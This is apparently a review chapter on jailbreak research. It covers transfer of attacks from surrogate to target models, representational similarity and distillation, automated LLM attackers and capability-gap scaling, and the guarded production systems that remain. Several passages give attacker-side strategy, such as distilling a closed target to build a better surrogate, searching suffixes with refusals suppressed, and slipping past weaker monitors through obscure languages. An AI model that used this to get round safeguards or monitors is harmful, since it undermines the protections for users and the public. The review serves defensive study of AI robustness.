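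*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) uses "transfer attack" to mean transfer between requests rather than between models. The paper considers a person without expertise who has a list of 70 known jailbreaks and doesn't know which to use. A bandit algorithm tries different jailbreaks on a set of practice requests and gradually favours those that succeed. The attacker then applies what the algorithm has learned to new requests on the same model.

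The algorithm reached success rates of up to 97%, averaged over 15 open models. Trying all 70 jailbreaks on each of the 9,036 practice requests would take more than 630,000 queries. The algorithm needs far fewer, but even one attempt per practice request means about 9,000 queries to the target itself, which a vendor could notice. The paper also includes a small case study of a successful attack on Grok, xAI's commercial model. Its main results are evidence about how to choose between known jailbreaks, not about how well they transfer from one model to another.

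| Study | Surrogate | Target | What the study counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mean of two sets of 169 attacks; the model Octopus-SEval-14B is the judge | 20.8% |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4.1 | Same | 29.5% |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Same | 36.2% |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-7B (open) | Same | 41.9% |
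| Dumitrescu and colleagues | LLaDA | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Prompts from 20 offline runs per request | 74.3% |
| Dumitrescu and colleagues | LLaDA | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Same | 83.3% |
| Dumitrescu and colleagues | LLaDA | Qwen2.5-7B (open) | Same | 86.9% |
| Shukla and colleagues | None; the attack learns on the target | 15 open models | 1,239 requests; the model Gemma 3 27B is the judge | Up to 97% |

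### Why the rates can't be averaged

Qwen2.5-7B appears twice in the table, at 41.9% and 86.9%. The model is the same, so the difference must come from the attacks and how each study tested them. An average of 64% would describe neither attack. Averaging the rates for commercial models would be even worse, because the two transfer studies have no commercial target in common.

The attack method alone makes a large difference to the transfer rate, so a model has no single rate that a buyer or regulator could look up. Dumitrescu and colleagues report that their method succeeded 83.3% of the time on Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 54.7% for an earlier method. Both methods avoid safety neurons, but the earlier one has to train a separate model to write the prompts.

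The choice of requests matters about as much. When Wu and colleagues ran the first version of their search directly against Qwen2.5-14B, it succeeded on 71.6% of their own test cases but 37.0% of those from JailbreakBench, a standard public set. Shukla and colleagues found that harmful questions in technical language had an 11% higher success rate on average than simple ones, even without a jailbreak. The 2023 requests were also repetitive. Meade and colleagues counted 25 that included the word "bomb", and a suffix that worked for one would probably work for many of the others.

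The judges also use different criteria. Wu and colleagues count a response as a success if their judge scores it at least 0.5 for unsafety on a scale from 0 to 1. A second judge gave similar results on the surrogate, which suggests that the choice of judge mattered little there, but doesn't show that the answers would help a criminal. Shukla and colleagues show their judge the original request instead of the disguised one, so that it can assess whether the response serves the original purpose. An unpleasant but irrelevant response should fail this test, but might pass one that checks only for unsafe content. Meade and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores whether a harmful response is useful or even on topic.

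Comparisons within one study are more trustworthy. Wu and colleagues tested every model with the same attacks from the same surrogate and used the same judge. The three closed models in their main comparison all had lower transfer rates than the six open ones, which ranged from 41.2% to 60.6%. With 169 attacks in each set, a rate of around 36% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The gap between GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could therefore be due to chance, but the gap between Claude and the open models is too large for that. Wu and colleagues mention vendors' filters, model size and differences in safety training as possible causes, but their experiment can't separate them.

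All of the closed targets in the table are also old or small by the standards of late 2026, so none of these studies measures transfer to the leading models of that time. The newest target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025. The two highest commercial rates come from Gemini Flash and Flash-Lite, which Google built for speed and low cost and which were never its best models.

Newer models are not necessarily better at resisting transferred attacks. In the 2023 results, GPT-4 resisted the suffixes more than GPT-3.5 did, and Claude 2 more than Claude 1. But in the study by Wu and colleagues, the attacks succeeded 41.9% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B and 60.6% on Qwen3.5-9B, a later and slightly larger model from the same developer.

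## Why some jailbreaks transfer: the twenty-model study

An attacker choosing a surrogate wants to predict which attacks will also work on the target, but published transfer rates vary too much to help. To find what predicts transfer, Angell and colleagues tried the same jailbreaks on 20 open-weight models and compared the results with how similarly the models process ordinary text. A jailbreak was more likely to transfer when it worked reliably on the source model and when the two models were similar internally, though researchers still disagree about why.

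### Strength and success

The researchers tested 20 models with 500 million to 70 billion parameters: seven from Meta's Llama 3 series, seven from Google's Gemma series and six from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series. They applied 33 ready-made jailbreak strategies to each of 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, which gave 10,329 prompts. The strategies include role-play, persuasive rewording, ciphers and suffixes from earlier work. Each model answered every prompt ten times, giving about two million answers in total.

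GPT-4o-mini then scored each answer against the original request, from 0 for a safe or irrelevant answer to 1 for one that fully helped with the harmful task. Let $p$ be the original request, $\tilde p$ the disguised version, $r_1,\dots,r_{10}$ the ten answers from model $M$, and $J$ the judge's score. The strength of a jailbreak is its mean score,

$$\mu(\tilde p, M) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} J(p, r_j),$$

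and its success is its highest score,

$$\delta(\tilde p, M) = \max_{j} J(p, r_j).$$

Strength measures how reliably a prompt gets past a model's safeguards, and success measures the most harmful answer it draws in ten tries. A prompt that draws nine refusals and one fully harmful answer has a strength of 0.1 and a success of 1. A prompt that draws ten half-useful answers scores 0.5 on both.

The distinction matters because answers to the same prompt varied. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten answers included both a 0 and a 1, so a study that drew only one answer could have recorded either score. Even ten may be too few. In a February talk about the work, Angell (2026) called ten samples "nowhere near enough" because some harmful answers appear only once in thousands of attempts.

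In this part of the study, the researchers gave every model the same prompts and treated each model in turn as the source. The results show whether the same jailbreaks work on two models. This is a weaker test of the three-stage account than developing an attack on one model and trying it on another, which the researchers did not do here.

### Similarity

Researchers can compare which prompts each of two models represents as close together. They can't directly compare the lists of numbers that the models update as they process a prompt, because the lists differ in length and the same position can mean different things in each model.

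Angell and colleagues took 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded each model's list at the end of each prompt, about four fifths of the way through the model's layers. For every prompt they found the 100 others with the closest lists and drew a link to each. The links form a graph, $G_A$ for model A and $G_B$ for model B. The similarity of the two models is the number of links found in both graphs, divided by the number found in at least one:

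$$\text{similarity}(A,B) = \frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|}.$$

An invented example with six prompts, and one link from each instead of 100, shows the calculation.

| Prompt | Closest prompt in model A | Closest prompt in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | Birthday cake recipe | Birthday cake recipe |
| Birthday cake recipe | Bread recipe | Birthday poem |
| Birthday poem | Limerick about rain | Birthday cake recipe |
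| Limerick about rain | Birthday poem | Birthday poem |
| Flat bicycle tyre | Squeaky brakes | Squeaky brakes |
| Squeaky brakes | Flat bicycle tyre | Flat bicycle tyre |

Model A puts the birthday cake with the other recipe, while model B puts it with the other birthday prompt. The models share four links, and each has two that the other lacks. That makes eight different links, so the similarity is 4/8, or 0.5.

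Few pairs scored above 0.5. With 100 links per prompt, a score of 0.5 means two models share about 67 of each prompt's 100 neighbours on average. Two unrelated graphs would share about one, for a score of roughly 0.005, so even a pair that scores 0.28 overlaps far more than unrelated graphs would.

The researchers used only harmless prompts so that the measure would not just reflect two models refusing the same things. They took the measure from work on the "platonic representation hypothesis", the idea that models trained in different ways converge on similar representations of the world. But they chose to apply it four fifths of the way through the layers because that depth predicted transfer best, so the reported relationship may be a little stronger than it would be on a new set of models.

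### What predicted transfer

For each pair of models, the researchers measured how well a prompt's strength on the source model predicted its success on the target. A prompt succeeded if the best of the target's ten answers scored at least 0.5. They used a standard statistic, the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen one that failed. An AUROC of 0.5 means that strength on the source predicts success no better than a coin toss, and 1 means that every successful prompt was stronger on the source than every failed one.

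A jailbreak's strength on the source model was a better guide to whether it would transfer when the source and target models were more similar. No highly similar pair had a low AUROC, although some dissimilar pairs had a high one. An attacker could therefore expect useful results from a surrogate that closely resembles the target, but might also get them from one that doesn't.

The AUROC can be high even when few attacks transfer. Suppose 3,000 prompts work on the source but only the strongest 100 of them work on the target. The AUROC is a perfect 1, yet the transfer rate is about 3%. Angell said that success rates in the study were "actually pretty low", since all 20 models had gone through safety training. The finding mainly helps an attacker choose which prompts to try first.

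The researchers count 380 pairs, but this counts each pair of models twice, once in each direction. Because they average the two directions and similarity is the same in both, there are only 190 distinct results, and each model appears in 19 of them. The trend was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which the researchers take as a sign that the relationship strengthens with size. But only six models are that large, and three of them are successive versions of the same 70-billion-parameter Llama. Six models make only 15 pairs, which is too few to confirm this.

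*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2026), the version published at a 2026 conference, covers the same 20 models and 33 strategies but claims more boldly that similarity and strength "systematically shape transfer". In the talk, Angell said more cautiously that similarity "loosely correlates" with transfer.

The conference version also reports that persona-style jailbreaks, which give the model a role or a plausible reason to help, transferred far more often than ciphers. The researchers suggest that natural language draws on representations that models share, while a cipher depends on the quirks of one model. A simpler reason is that many models can't decode the cipher. In one example from the talk, a model received a request for a malicious program, written without vowels, and answered about ordinary remote login instead. Angell added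 that suffix attacks transfer less well than the original 2023 paper claims, which agrees with the retest by Meade and colleagues.

### Testing for causation

Models that are alike internally are often alike in other ways, so a correlation can't show that similarity causes transfer. Angell and colleagues therefore tried to make pairs of models more similar to see whether transfer increased. They used distillation, which trains one model, the student, to imitate the answers of another, the teacher. The student serves as the attacker's surrogate and the teacher as the target.

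The researchers collected the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and trained the student on them. They never asked the teacher a harmful question. They also mixed in the student's own refusals. According to Angell, this kind of training destroys a model's safeguards without them.

They did this with three pairs of models, each pair combining two families. When Qwen2.5 14B learned from Gemma 2 27B, their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means they went from sharing about 44 of every 100 neighbours to about 59. Similarity in the other two pairs rose by 0.10 to 0.12. Distillation between two Llama models hardly changed their similarity, perhaps because they already had so much training in common.

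To measure transfer, the researchers selected the prompts whose strength on the student reached some threshold $\tau$ and averaged their success on the teacher:

$$\frac{1}{|S_\tau|}\sum_{\tilde p \in S_\tau} \delta(\tilde p, \text{teacher}), \qquad S_\tau = \{\tilde p : \mu(\tilde p, \text{student}) \ge \tau\}.$$

This average rose in all three pairs at every threshold tested, from 0.5 to 0.9. The increase was small for the two pairs of smaller models and larger for the third pair, Gemma and Qwen2.5 14B.

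The teacher and the 10,329 prompts stayed the same, so the same prompts could break the teacher before and after distillation. Only the selection $S_\tau$ changed, because a prompt's performance on the student had become a better predictor of its performance on the teacher. This would spare an attacker some failed queries to the target, but it would not give them any new prompts that work.

A well-known persona jailbreak worked very well on Qwen2.5 7B, with an average strength close to 0.9, but poorly on Llama 3.1 8B. After Qwen learned from Llama's harmless answers, it began to refuse this jailbreak too. Someone using the distilled Qwen as a surrogate for Llama would then correctly filter out the prompt. Angell warned against drawing broad conclusions from this example, which the researchers chose because the effect was so clear.

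In a further experiment, closer to what an attacker would do, the researchers used the 2023 search method to develop new suffixes on each student before and after distillation. To set a target for the search, they suppressed the student's refusal direction and recorded its answer to each harmful request. They then looked for a suffix that would make the intact student give the same answer. Like the attack by Dumitrescu and colleagues, this method uses the surrogate both with and without its refusals.

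Suffixes from the distilled students transferred better in all three pairs. Angell described the gain, relative to the original student, as marginal for the smallest models and almost 50% or more for larger ones. The transfer rates cover only suffixes that had already worked on the student. If fewer suffixes worked on the distilled student, the attacker could have a higher transfer rate without gaining any more working attacks.

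The experiments show that training a surrogate on the target's answers can improve transfer. They are weaker evidence that similarity causes the improvement, because distillation also changes much else about a model, such as its style and habits of answering. Similarity also rose quickly and then levelled off, while transfer followed a different curve. The researchers suggest the curves differ because they measured similarity at a single layer, while transfer depends on the whole model. When someone at the talk asked whether the student's new resistance came from the teacher or was a side effect of any extra training, Angell said there was not enough evidence to tell.

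### Rival explanations

Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit flaws in how models represent text, and that similar models have the same flaws. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an earlier proposal about image classifiers, made in 2019, that different models learn similar "non-robust features", patterns that help a model classify images but that a slight change can disrupt. An attack on such a pattern would work on any model that had learned it.

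Gaps in safety training could produce much the same results. Developers can train a model to refuse only the kinds of request they think to include. If several developers leave out the same kind of disguise, it will work on all their models, however those models represent text. The persona jailbreak that worked on Qwen2.5 7B fits this account. According to Angell, it was very effective on three to six of the 20 models, including the Gemma 2 models, and weak on the rest. Qwen and Gemma come from different developers and are less similar than models from one family, so a gap that only some developers had closed seems a more natural explanation than similarity between the models.

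Someone at the talk made the related objection that a Llama model before refusal training and the same model afterwards would represent harmless prompts almost identically but respond to harmful ones in completely different ways. Angell accepted that one could construct such a counterexample, but replied that harmless prompts are a harder test, which makes a correlation found with them more impressive. That is a fair defence of the correlation, but the objection still limits its use, because an abliterated copy of a target would probably score as very similar to the original and still be a poor surrogate.

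However, gaps in safety training don't easily explain the distillation results. The students' training data contained no jailbreaks and no refusals from their teachers, yet after distillation, their responses to jailbreaks better predicted their teachers' responses. The evidence supports the paper's limited claim that poor safety training doesn't fully explain why jailbreaks transfer.

The effect of shared training data is harder to separate from that of similarity. Models from the same family were more similar than models from different families, and Angell noted that they may have learned from the same data or from one another. About 30% of the pairs in the study are from the same family. The distillation experiment doesn't settle the question either, because distillation trains the student on new data from the teacher. The result would have been the same if shared data caused both the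 similarity and the transfer. The difference hardly matters to an attacker, because a surrogate that learned from the target is the better choice under either explanation. Zou and colleagues made the same point about Vicuna and ChatGPT.

Common ancestry helps predict which jailbreaks will transfer. *One Leak Away* (2025) studied models adapted from the same open-weight Llama 2 chat model. The researchers used the original model's internal representations to predict which jailbreaks would work on an adapted version they had not seen, and were right about 75% of the time. How impressive this is depends on how many of the jailbreaks transferred. If three quarters had failed, guessing "fail" every time would have been just as accurate. Still, a company that builds a product on a public model should assume that attackers can study the original.

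Lin's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, examines why attacks fail to transfer. This is not the Lin who surveyed uncensored models. The thesis looks at how much weight a model gives to each part of a prompt when inferring the user's intent. A jailbreak succeeds on the source model by shifting weight away from the harmful words. The search for a jailbreak often fits this shift too closely to the source model, so a target that weighs the words differently can still detect the harmful request and refuse it.

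Lin's main example is an attack developed on the smaller Llama 2 chat model and tried on a larger one. It shows that an attack fitted to one model by a search may not transfer even within the same family. This agrees with what Meade and colleagues found for Llama 2. It is also compatible with the twenty-model study, because most of the 33 strategies in that study use ordinary wording that nobody had fitted to a particular model. Lin's remedy is to spread the model's attention evenly over the prompt, so that the attack relies less on any one model's pattern of weights.

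Angell suspects that different jailbreaks exploit different weaknesses, which would explain why several research groups have failed to find a single underlying cause. Suffixes seem to work by suppressing the refusal direction. Persona prompts may instead create a conflict between a model's training to be helpful and its training to be harmless. These two weaknesses may not transfer between the same pairs of models.

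### Where transfer breaks down

Many models accept images as well as text, and an attacker can search for a small change to an image that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this on more than 40 open models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024). The altered images worked on the models used to develop them but had little or no effect on others. Developing an image on several models at once did not help. A second team reported the same failure in 2024.

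Image jailbreaks don't transfer between models as text jailbreaks do, which suggests that jailbreaks don't simply exploit flaws common to all models. Gupta and colleagues explain the difference by where an attack acts. Some attacks change the input, which every model receives in the same form, while others change a model's internal representation of the input, which differs between models.

They show why this matters with a simplified network that turns an input $x$ into a list of internal numbers $\phi(x)$ and multiplies them by weights $w$ to get its output:

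$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x).$$

A second network stores $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ instead of $\phi(x)$ and uses the weights $Q^{T}w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix such as a rotation. The two changes cancel out, so both networks give the same output for every input despite their different internal representations. An attack that changes $x$ therefore transfers perfectly.

Now suppose the attacker adds $\delta$ directly to the internal numbers. The original network's output changes by $w\cdot\delta$, and the other network's output changes by $w\cdot Q\delta$. For example, if there are two internal numbers and $w=\delta=(1,0)$, the attack changes the original network's output by 1. If $Q$ is a quarter turn, then $Q\delta=(0,1)$ and the other network's output doesn't change.

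Less of the attack's effect carries over as the list gets longer. After a random rotation of $H$ numbers, the average size of the effect is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ of the original. For 4,096 numbers, a common length in models with seven or eight billion parameters, that is 1.2%, and half the time the effect is in the wrong direction. Real models are not random rotations of one another, so the calculation illustrates the problem but does not predict actual transfer rates.

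Gupta and colleagues then tested the idea on real models. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. Attacks that changed the images transferred between classifiers, but attacks that changed a classifier's internal numbers mostly didn't. For language models, they developed a prefix of numbers that they inserted directly into the model in place of words. The prefix could jailbreak the model it was developed on but almost never affected others, unless the models' internal arrangements were closely aligned.

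The 2026 version of *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* applies this to image jailbreaks. Different language models can all read the same text, but each vision-language model has its own component for converting an image into internal numbers, so changing the image is much like attacking the model's internals. Text suffixes, by contrast, could transfer between vision-language models. The researchers developed each suffix on two of 16 such models and tested it on the other 14. A single suffix could succeed every time on some targets and never on others, and there was some sign that suffixes transferred better between models built from the same language model.

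A common input makes transfer possible, but it can't explain why the same suffix works on one target and fails on another. Similarity between models might explain this, but the term has different meanings in the two papers. Rotating a network's internal representations leaves the distances between prompts unchanged, so Angell and colleagues' measure would give the network and its rotated copy a perfect score of 1. An internal attack could still fail to transfer, because it depends on the individual numbers matching. Text attacks don't have this requirement, which may be why an attack that Wu and colleagues tuned inside one model could still work on others after they converted it back into words.

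Gupta and colleagues made some image jailbreaks that did transfer, but only between models with closely aligned internals. Lin instead attributes failed transfer to the search, which settles on features specific to the source model, so a slight change can break the attack. Lin's method steers the search away from these features to improve transfer. Until such methods work reliably, an attacker who prepares on an open model is more likely to succeed with text.

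### Open-weight targets only

The twenty-model study tested only open-weight targets, which is its main limit. The paper's list of limitations mentions "black-box" models, but its table of models contains none. All 20 models handle only text, none has more than 70 billion parameters, and the newest dates from 2024. The similarity measure also requires access to the internals of both models, so an attacker can't calculate it for a commercial target.

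An attacker could distill a closed model, because distillation needs only answers to harmless questions, which a filter for harmful requests should not block. The vendor might still notice one customer collecting 52,000 answers. The bigger doubt is whether distillation would work when the teacher is much larger than the student. In the experiments, teachers were at most about two and a half times as large as their students, but a leading commercial model may be many times larger than any surrogate an attacker can afford to train. Angell and colleagues suggest that a student's capacity limits how closely it can resemble its teacher.

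Production systems also have external classifiers, which the study left out but recommends as a defence. Zou, Wu and their colleagues showed that some text attacks transfer from open models to commercial ones. More of these attacks transfer to Gemini than to Claude, but only the vendors have the parameters needed to test directly whether similarity explains the difference.

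## Language models as jailbreak writers

An attacker who can query the target doesn't need a surrogate that resembles it. They can have a language model write a jailbreak, read the target's reply and try an improved version. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) assumes such an attacker, who controls one model that writes prompts and another that scores the replies. The weakly guarded model then writes the jailbreaks instead of standing in for the target. This departs from the three-stage account, because the attacker develops the jailbreak on the target itself, and the vendor of a commercial target could notice any of those queries.

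*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026), a paper on OpenAI's automated attackers, measured how much an attacker benefits from seeing its target's replies. The attacker, an internal model built to help with any request, tried to make a GPT-5-series model break its operator's instructions. With the same number of queries, it succeeded more often when it could learn from earlier attempts than when each attempt was independent. This advantage grew with the number of queries.

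### Six hundred pairs of models

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested whether more capable models write better jailbreaks. They retrained 22 open models to stop them from refusing, then used them to attack 29 targets: the original versions of the same 22 models and seven closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. This gave over 600 attacker-target pairs.

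Removing a model's refusals did not automatically make it good at writing jailbreaks. Some of the retrained models answered the harmful request themselves instead of trying to get an answer from the target, and the researchers had to train them further to stop them from doing this.

The attackers used four published methods. In PAIR and TAP, the attacker revises its prompts based on the target's replies. PAP tries a range of persuasive rewordings without revising them, and Crescendo works towards the harmful request over a conversation. A classifier that played no part in the attacks judged the replies. The attack success rate for each attacker-target pair is the share of 50 harmful requests for which at least one of about 25 attempts succeeded, using whichever method did best, so it measures how often a persistent attacker succeeds.

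### What makes a good attacker

The researchers measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. The attackers scored between 15% and 62%, and their average success against all targets rose almost linearly with this score. The paper reports a rank correlation above 0.88 in its introduction and above 0.84 in its results. A correlation of 1 would mean that the attackers ranked in the same order on the test and in the attacks.

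When the researchers used only PAIR on a smaller set of pairs, the correlation was weaker, at 0.67, and 0.62 on a second set of requests about catastrophic harms. In the main results against closed targets, only the most capable attackers used TAP, the most effective of the four methods, so some of their advantage there may come from TAP.

Success correlated most strongly with scores on the social-science questions, including psychology, and less strongly with science and engineering scores. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that good attackers rely on psychological insight and persuasion. This is plausible, but a multiple-choice test doesn't measure persuasion, and capable models do well on nearly every subject.

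The quality of the scoring model mattered less than expected. With the same writing model, a better scorer was better at picking out the most promising prompt, but the share of requests broken in 25 attempts hardly changed. Someone with a good writing model therefore doesn't need an expensive commercial model to grade the replies, as long as they can make the extra queries.

### The gap between attacker and target

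More capable targets were harder to break. Panfilov and colleagues explain this by the gap in capability between attacker and target, which they measure using odds. A model that answers 80% of the test questions correctly gets four right for each one wrong, so its odds are 4. If $a$ is the attacker's score and $t$ the target's, the gap is the difference between the logarithms of their odds,

$$\delta = \ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

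For each target, the researchers then fitted a line that predicts the attack success rate $s$ from the gap,

$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = k\,\delta + b.$$

The predicted rate follows an S-shaped curve when plotted as a percentage. The number $k$ sets the curve's steepness, and $b$ sets how easily an attacker of equal capability can jailbreak the target.

The following illustrative example uses a target that scores 80% on the test, with $k=1.5$ and $b=1.2$. Both parameters are close to the middle of the values fitted to individual targets, leaving out four unusually resistant models.

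| Attacker's test score | Gap | Predicted share of requests broken |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −2.77 | 5% |
| 40% | −1.79 | 18% |
| 60% | −0.98 | 43% |
| 80% | 0 | 77% |
| 90% | 0.81 | 92% |

If the best available attacker improves from 60% to 80% while the target stays at 80%, the share of requests it can break rises from 43% to 77%. If the target instead improves from 80% to 90% while the attacker stays at 60%, the share falls from 43% to 18%.

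The position of the curve varies greatly between targets. By the paper's fitted values, an attacker as capable as its target would succeed on about 94% of requests against Qwen2.5 7B but only 14% against Llama 3 8B, a model of similar size. Someone who knows the capability gap between attacker and target but not the target's safety training could be badly wrong about the success rate.

Panfilov and colleagues excluded Llama 3 8B and the three Llama 2 models when fitting the overall trend because these models resisted attacks much better than their capability predicted. Across the remaining targets, capability accounted for 83% of the variation in the highest success rate that any attacker achieved ($R^2=0.83$). The four excluded models are some of the best evidence that safety training can protect a model regardless of its capability. That protection may also make models refuse harmless requests,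 which Llama 2 is known for.

The curve also fits the leading closed targets less well. The researchers report that the trend for Qwen2.5 models closely matched the results for closed reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. But when they fitted a separate curve to each target, the gap accounted for only 29% of the variation in success against OpenAI's o3 and 31% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with around 80% for most Qwen models. Every attacker was weaker than these closed targets, so the data cover only the lower part of the curve, where a fit is harder to establish. The paper's table of individual fits omits GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

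The size of the gap between the open and closed models is uncertain. The researchers tested the open models without letting them reason before answering, but took the closed models' scores from an outside testing company or from the vendors. If those tests allowed reasoning, the scores would overstate the closed models' lead.

### Newer attackers

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, tested four newer models as attackers without removing their refusals. They instructed each one to jailbreak nine targets in ten-turn conversations. Three LLM judges scored the replies, and a request counted as broken only if a reply got the maximum harm score.

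DeepSeek-R1 succeeded against at least one target on 90% of the 70 requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87% and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71%. The researchers' headline figure of 97% is higher because it counts every request on which any attacker succeeded against any target, so it does not measure how often a typical attacker-target pair succeeds.

The fourth attacker, Qwen3, broke only 13%, even though it has 235 billion parameters, over three times as many as the largest Qwen model in the 600-pair study. It often revealed its strategy to the target, or lost track of its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 had a milder version of this problem, sometimes withdrawing on ethical grounds after the target had already complied.

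Refusals by the attacker mattered more in *Scaling Patterns in Adversarial Alignment* (Nathanson, Matuszek and Williams, 2025), a study of more than 6,000 conversations between open models with 0.6 billion to 120 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B refused to attack 59% of the time, while Qwen2.5 72B refused 0.3%. Attackers that refused more often got much less harmful output from their targets. An uncensored model would be useful to someone whose preferred attacker behaves like this Llama model, but many ordinary models will write jailbreaks without modification.

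Excluding refusals, Nathanson and colleagues found that replies became more harmful as the attacker grew larger relative to the target. The correlation was 0.51, so relative size accounted for about a quarter of the variation between pairs. This only partly replicates the 600-pair study, because size is a cruder measure than a test score. A larger model may also have had different safety training, and the researchers warn that their result doesn't show that size causes the difference.

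Panfilov and colleagues acknowledged that their capability-gap framework might not capture a model trained specifically to attack, but noted that existing models of this kind often failed against newer targets. In 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-Red had overcome this limitation. Wallace and colleagues trained it against a varied group of models that were learning to resist, and say that it can break models it was not trained against. It also succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 with the same number of queries to the target. These are the company's own results, mostly for prompt injection, but they suggest that a general test could badly underestimate a specialised attacker.

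### Testing the forecasts

Panfilov and colleagues warn that stronger open models will threaten systems already in use. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites external data that put open models four to eight months behind closed ones. If this gap holds, a closed model left unchanged for eight months would face freely available attackers of roughly equal capability. On the illustrative curve, those attackers would succeed on 77% of requests.

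The results from newer attackers only partly support this warning. DeepSeek-R1, an open model, was the most successful attacker in the study by Hagendorff and colleagues. But the four attackers together got responses with the highest harm score from Claude 4 Sonnet on only two of the 70 requests, compared with 63 from DeepSeek-V3. Vendors also update their systems, so an attacker's advantage over an old version may not last.

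The other forecast is that human testers will become less effective as models overtake them. Panfilov and colleagues base it on treating a human as an attacker who scores 89.8% on MMLU-Pro and never improves. Real testers are harder to represent with a single score, because they can reuse a trick that worked on an earlier request, whereas the four automated methods start afresh each time. Human testers can also use language models themselves.

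The numbers behind this forecast are also unclear. The paper gives its curve a slope of 1.73 and a constant of −0.79. In the equation above, these values would mean that a human breaks 31% of requests on an equally capable target. But the constants fitted to the individual targets are mostly positive, and their median implies 77% when the four unusually resistant models are excluded, as they are in the forecast. The −0.79 may instead be the capability gap at which an attacker breaks half of the requests, which would put the success rate at equal capability at about 80%. The predicted success rate falls as targets improve under both readings, but the point at which human testing would stop being useful differs greatly between them.

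People can still break the leading models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, though its experts need far longer on some systems than they used to. Automated attackers may become better than people while people can still break these models. In scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition, Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 roughly matched human attackers when limited to a single attack, and did better when it could test attacks on the target. GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than either GPT-5.5 or the human attackers.

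### Does capability make a model safer?

The Institute's data suggest that more capable models are hardly any better at resisting attacks. The Institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks by human competitors. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance ($R^2=0.097$). The attacks came from a public contest that offered money for success, which the Institute ran with the security company Gray Swan. This was apparently the contest described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the Institute's work, Davies (2025) said that capable models tend to be "a bit better" at resisting, but that the large improvements came from companies' investment in defences.

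This result can be reconciled with the $R^2$ of 0.83 in the 600-pair study because the two figures measure different things. The 600-pair study included some very weak models, tested them with attackers of limited capability and left out the four models that best resisted attack for their capability. It also used the highest success rate that any attacker achieved, while the Institute used human attackers and averaged their success. If people are still more capable than most targets in the relevant ways, they would be near the top of the S-shaped curve, where differences in the target's capability have little effect and differences in safety training would stand out more.

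*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study with human attackers, compared three sizes of model and four approaches to controlling their behaviour. Larger models were harder to break when developers had used human feedback to train them to be helpful and harmless, but size made no clear difference with the other three approaches. A more capable model may be better at recognising a disguised request, but it also needs training to refuse one.

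The curve may also not fit systems with a separate safeguard classifier. Panfilov and colleagues don't describe any of their targets as having one, so their results can't settle the question, but an attack on such a system has to get past two models with different weaknesses. If, for example, a jailbreak gets past the main model's refusals on 40% of attempts and the classifier independently misses 5% of harmful answers, the attack succeeds on 2% of attempts. A more persuasive writer that got past the refusals on 80% of attempts would still succeed on only 4%, unless its prompts also made the classifier more likely to miss the answer.

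According to the Institute, the same model can be much harder to jailbreak for biological misuse than for other harmful purposes. The model's general capability is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. The Institute points to extra monitoring that covers only some subjects, and says biological misuse may also be easier to block because fewer legitimate requests resemble it.

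A more capable model can be easier to attack if its classifier doesn't improve with it. The Institute gives the example of an attacker and a model communicating in a language that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand. The important capability gap in that case is between the model and its monitor, and comparing the attacker with the target doesn't measure it.

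## The cost of breaking a guarded production model

An attacker who moves from a surrogate to a production system also has to get past the vendor's protections outside the model. For Claude Fable 5, a leading model released in June 2026, Anthropic lists safety classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring in addition to safety training. Offline monitoring checks past use for patterns of misuse, so it may reveal an attacker whose requests all got past the classifiers.

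Vendors' updates don't always make a production system stricter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes changes after launch that let many more harmless biology requests through.

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack success rate of 71% with access to the guarded system and 33% without it.

### The AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit in Berkeley, has tried to estimate the cost of breaking such systems. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 through their APIs in June and July 2026. It tested each system as a whole, so the results can't show how much protection came from the vendor's classifiers and how much from the model's own refusals.

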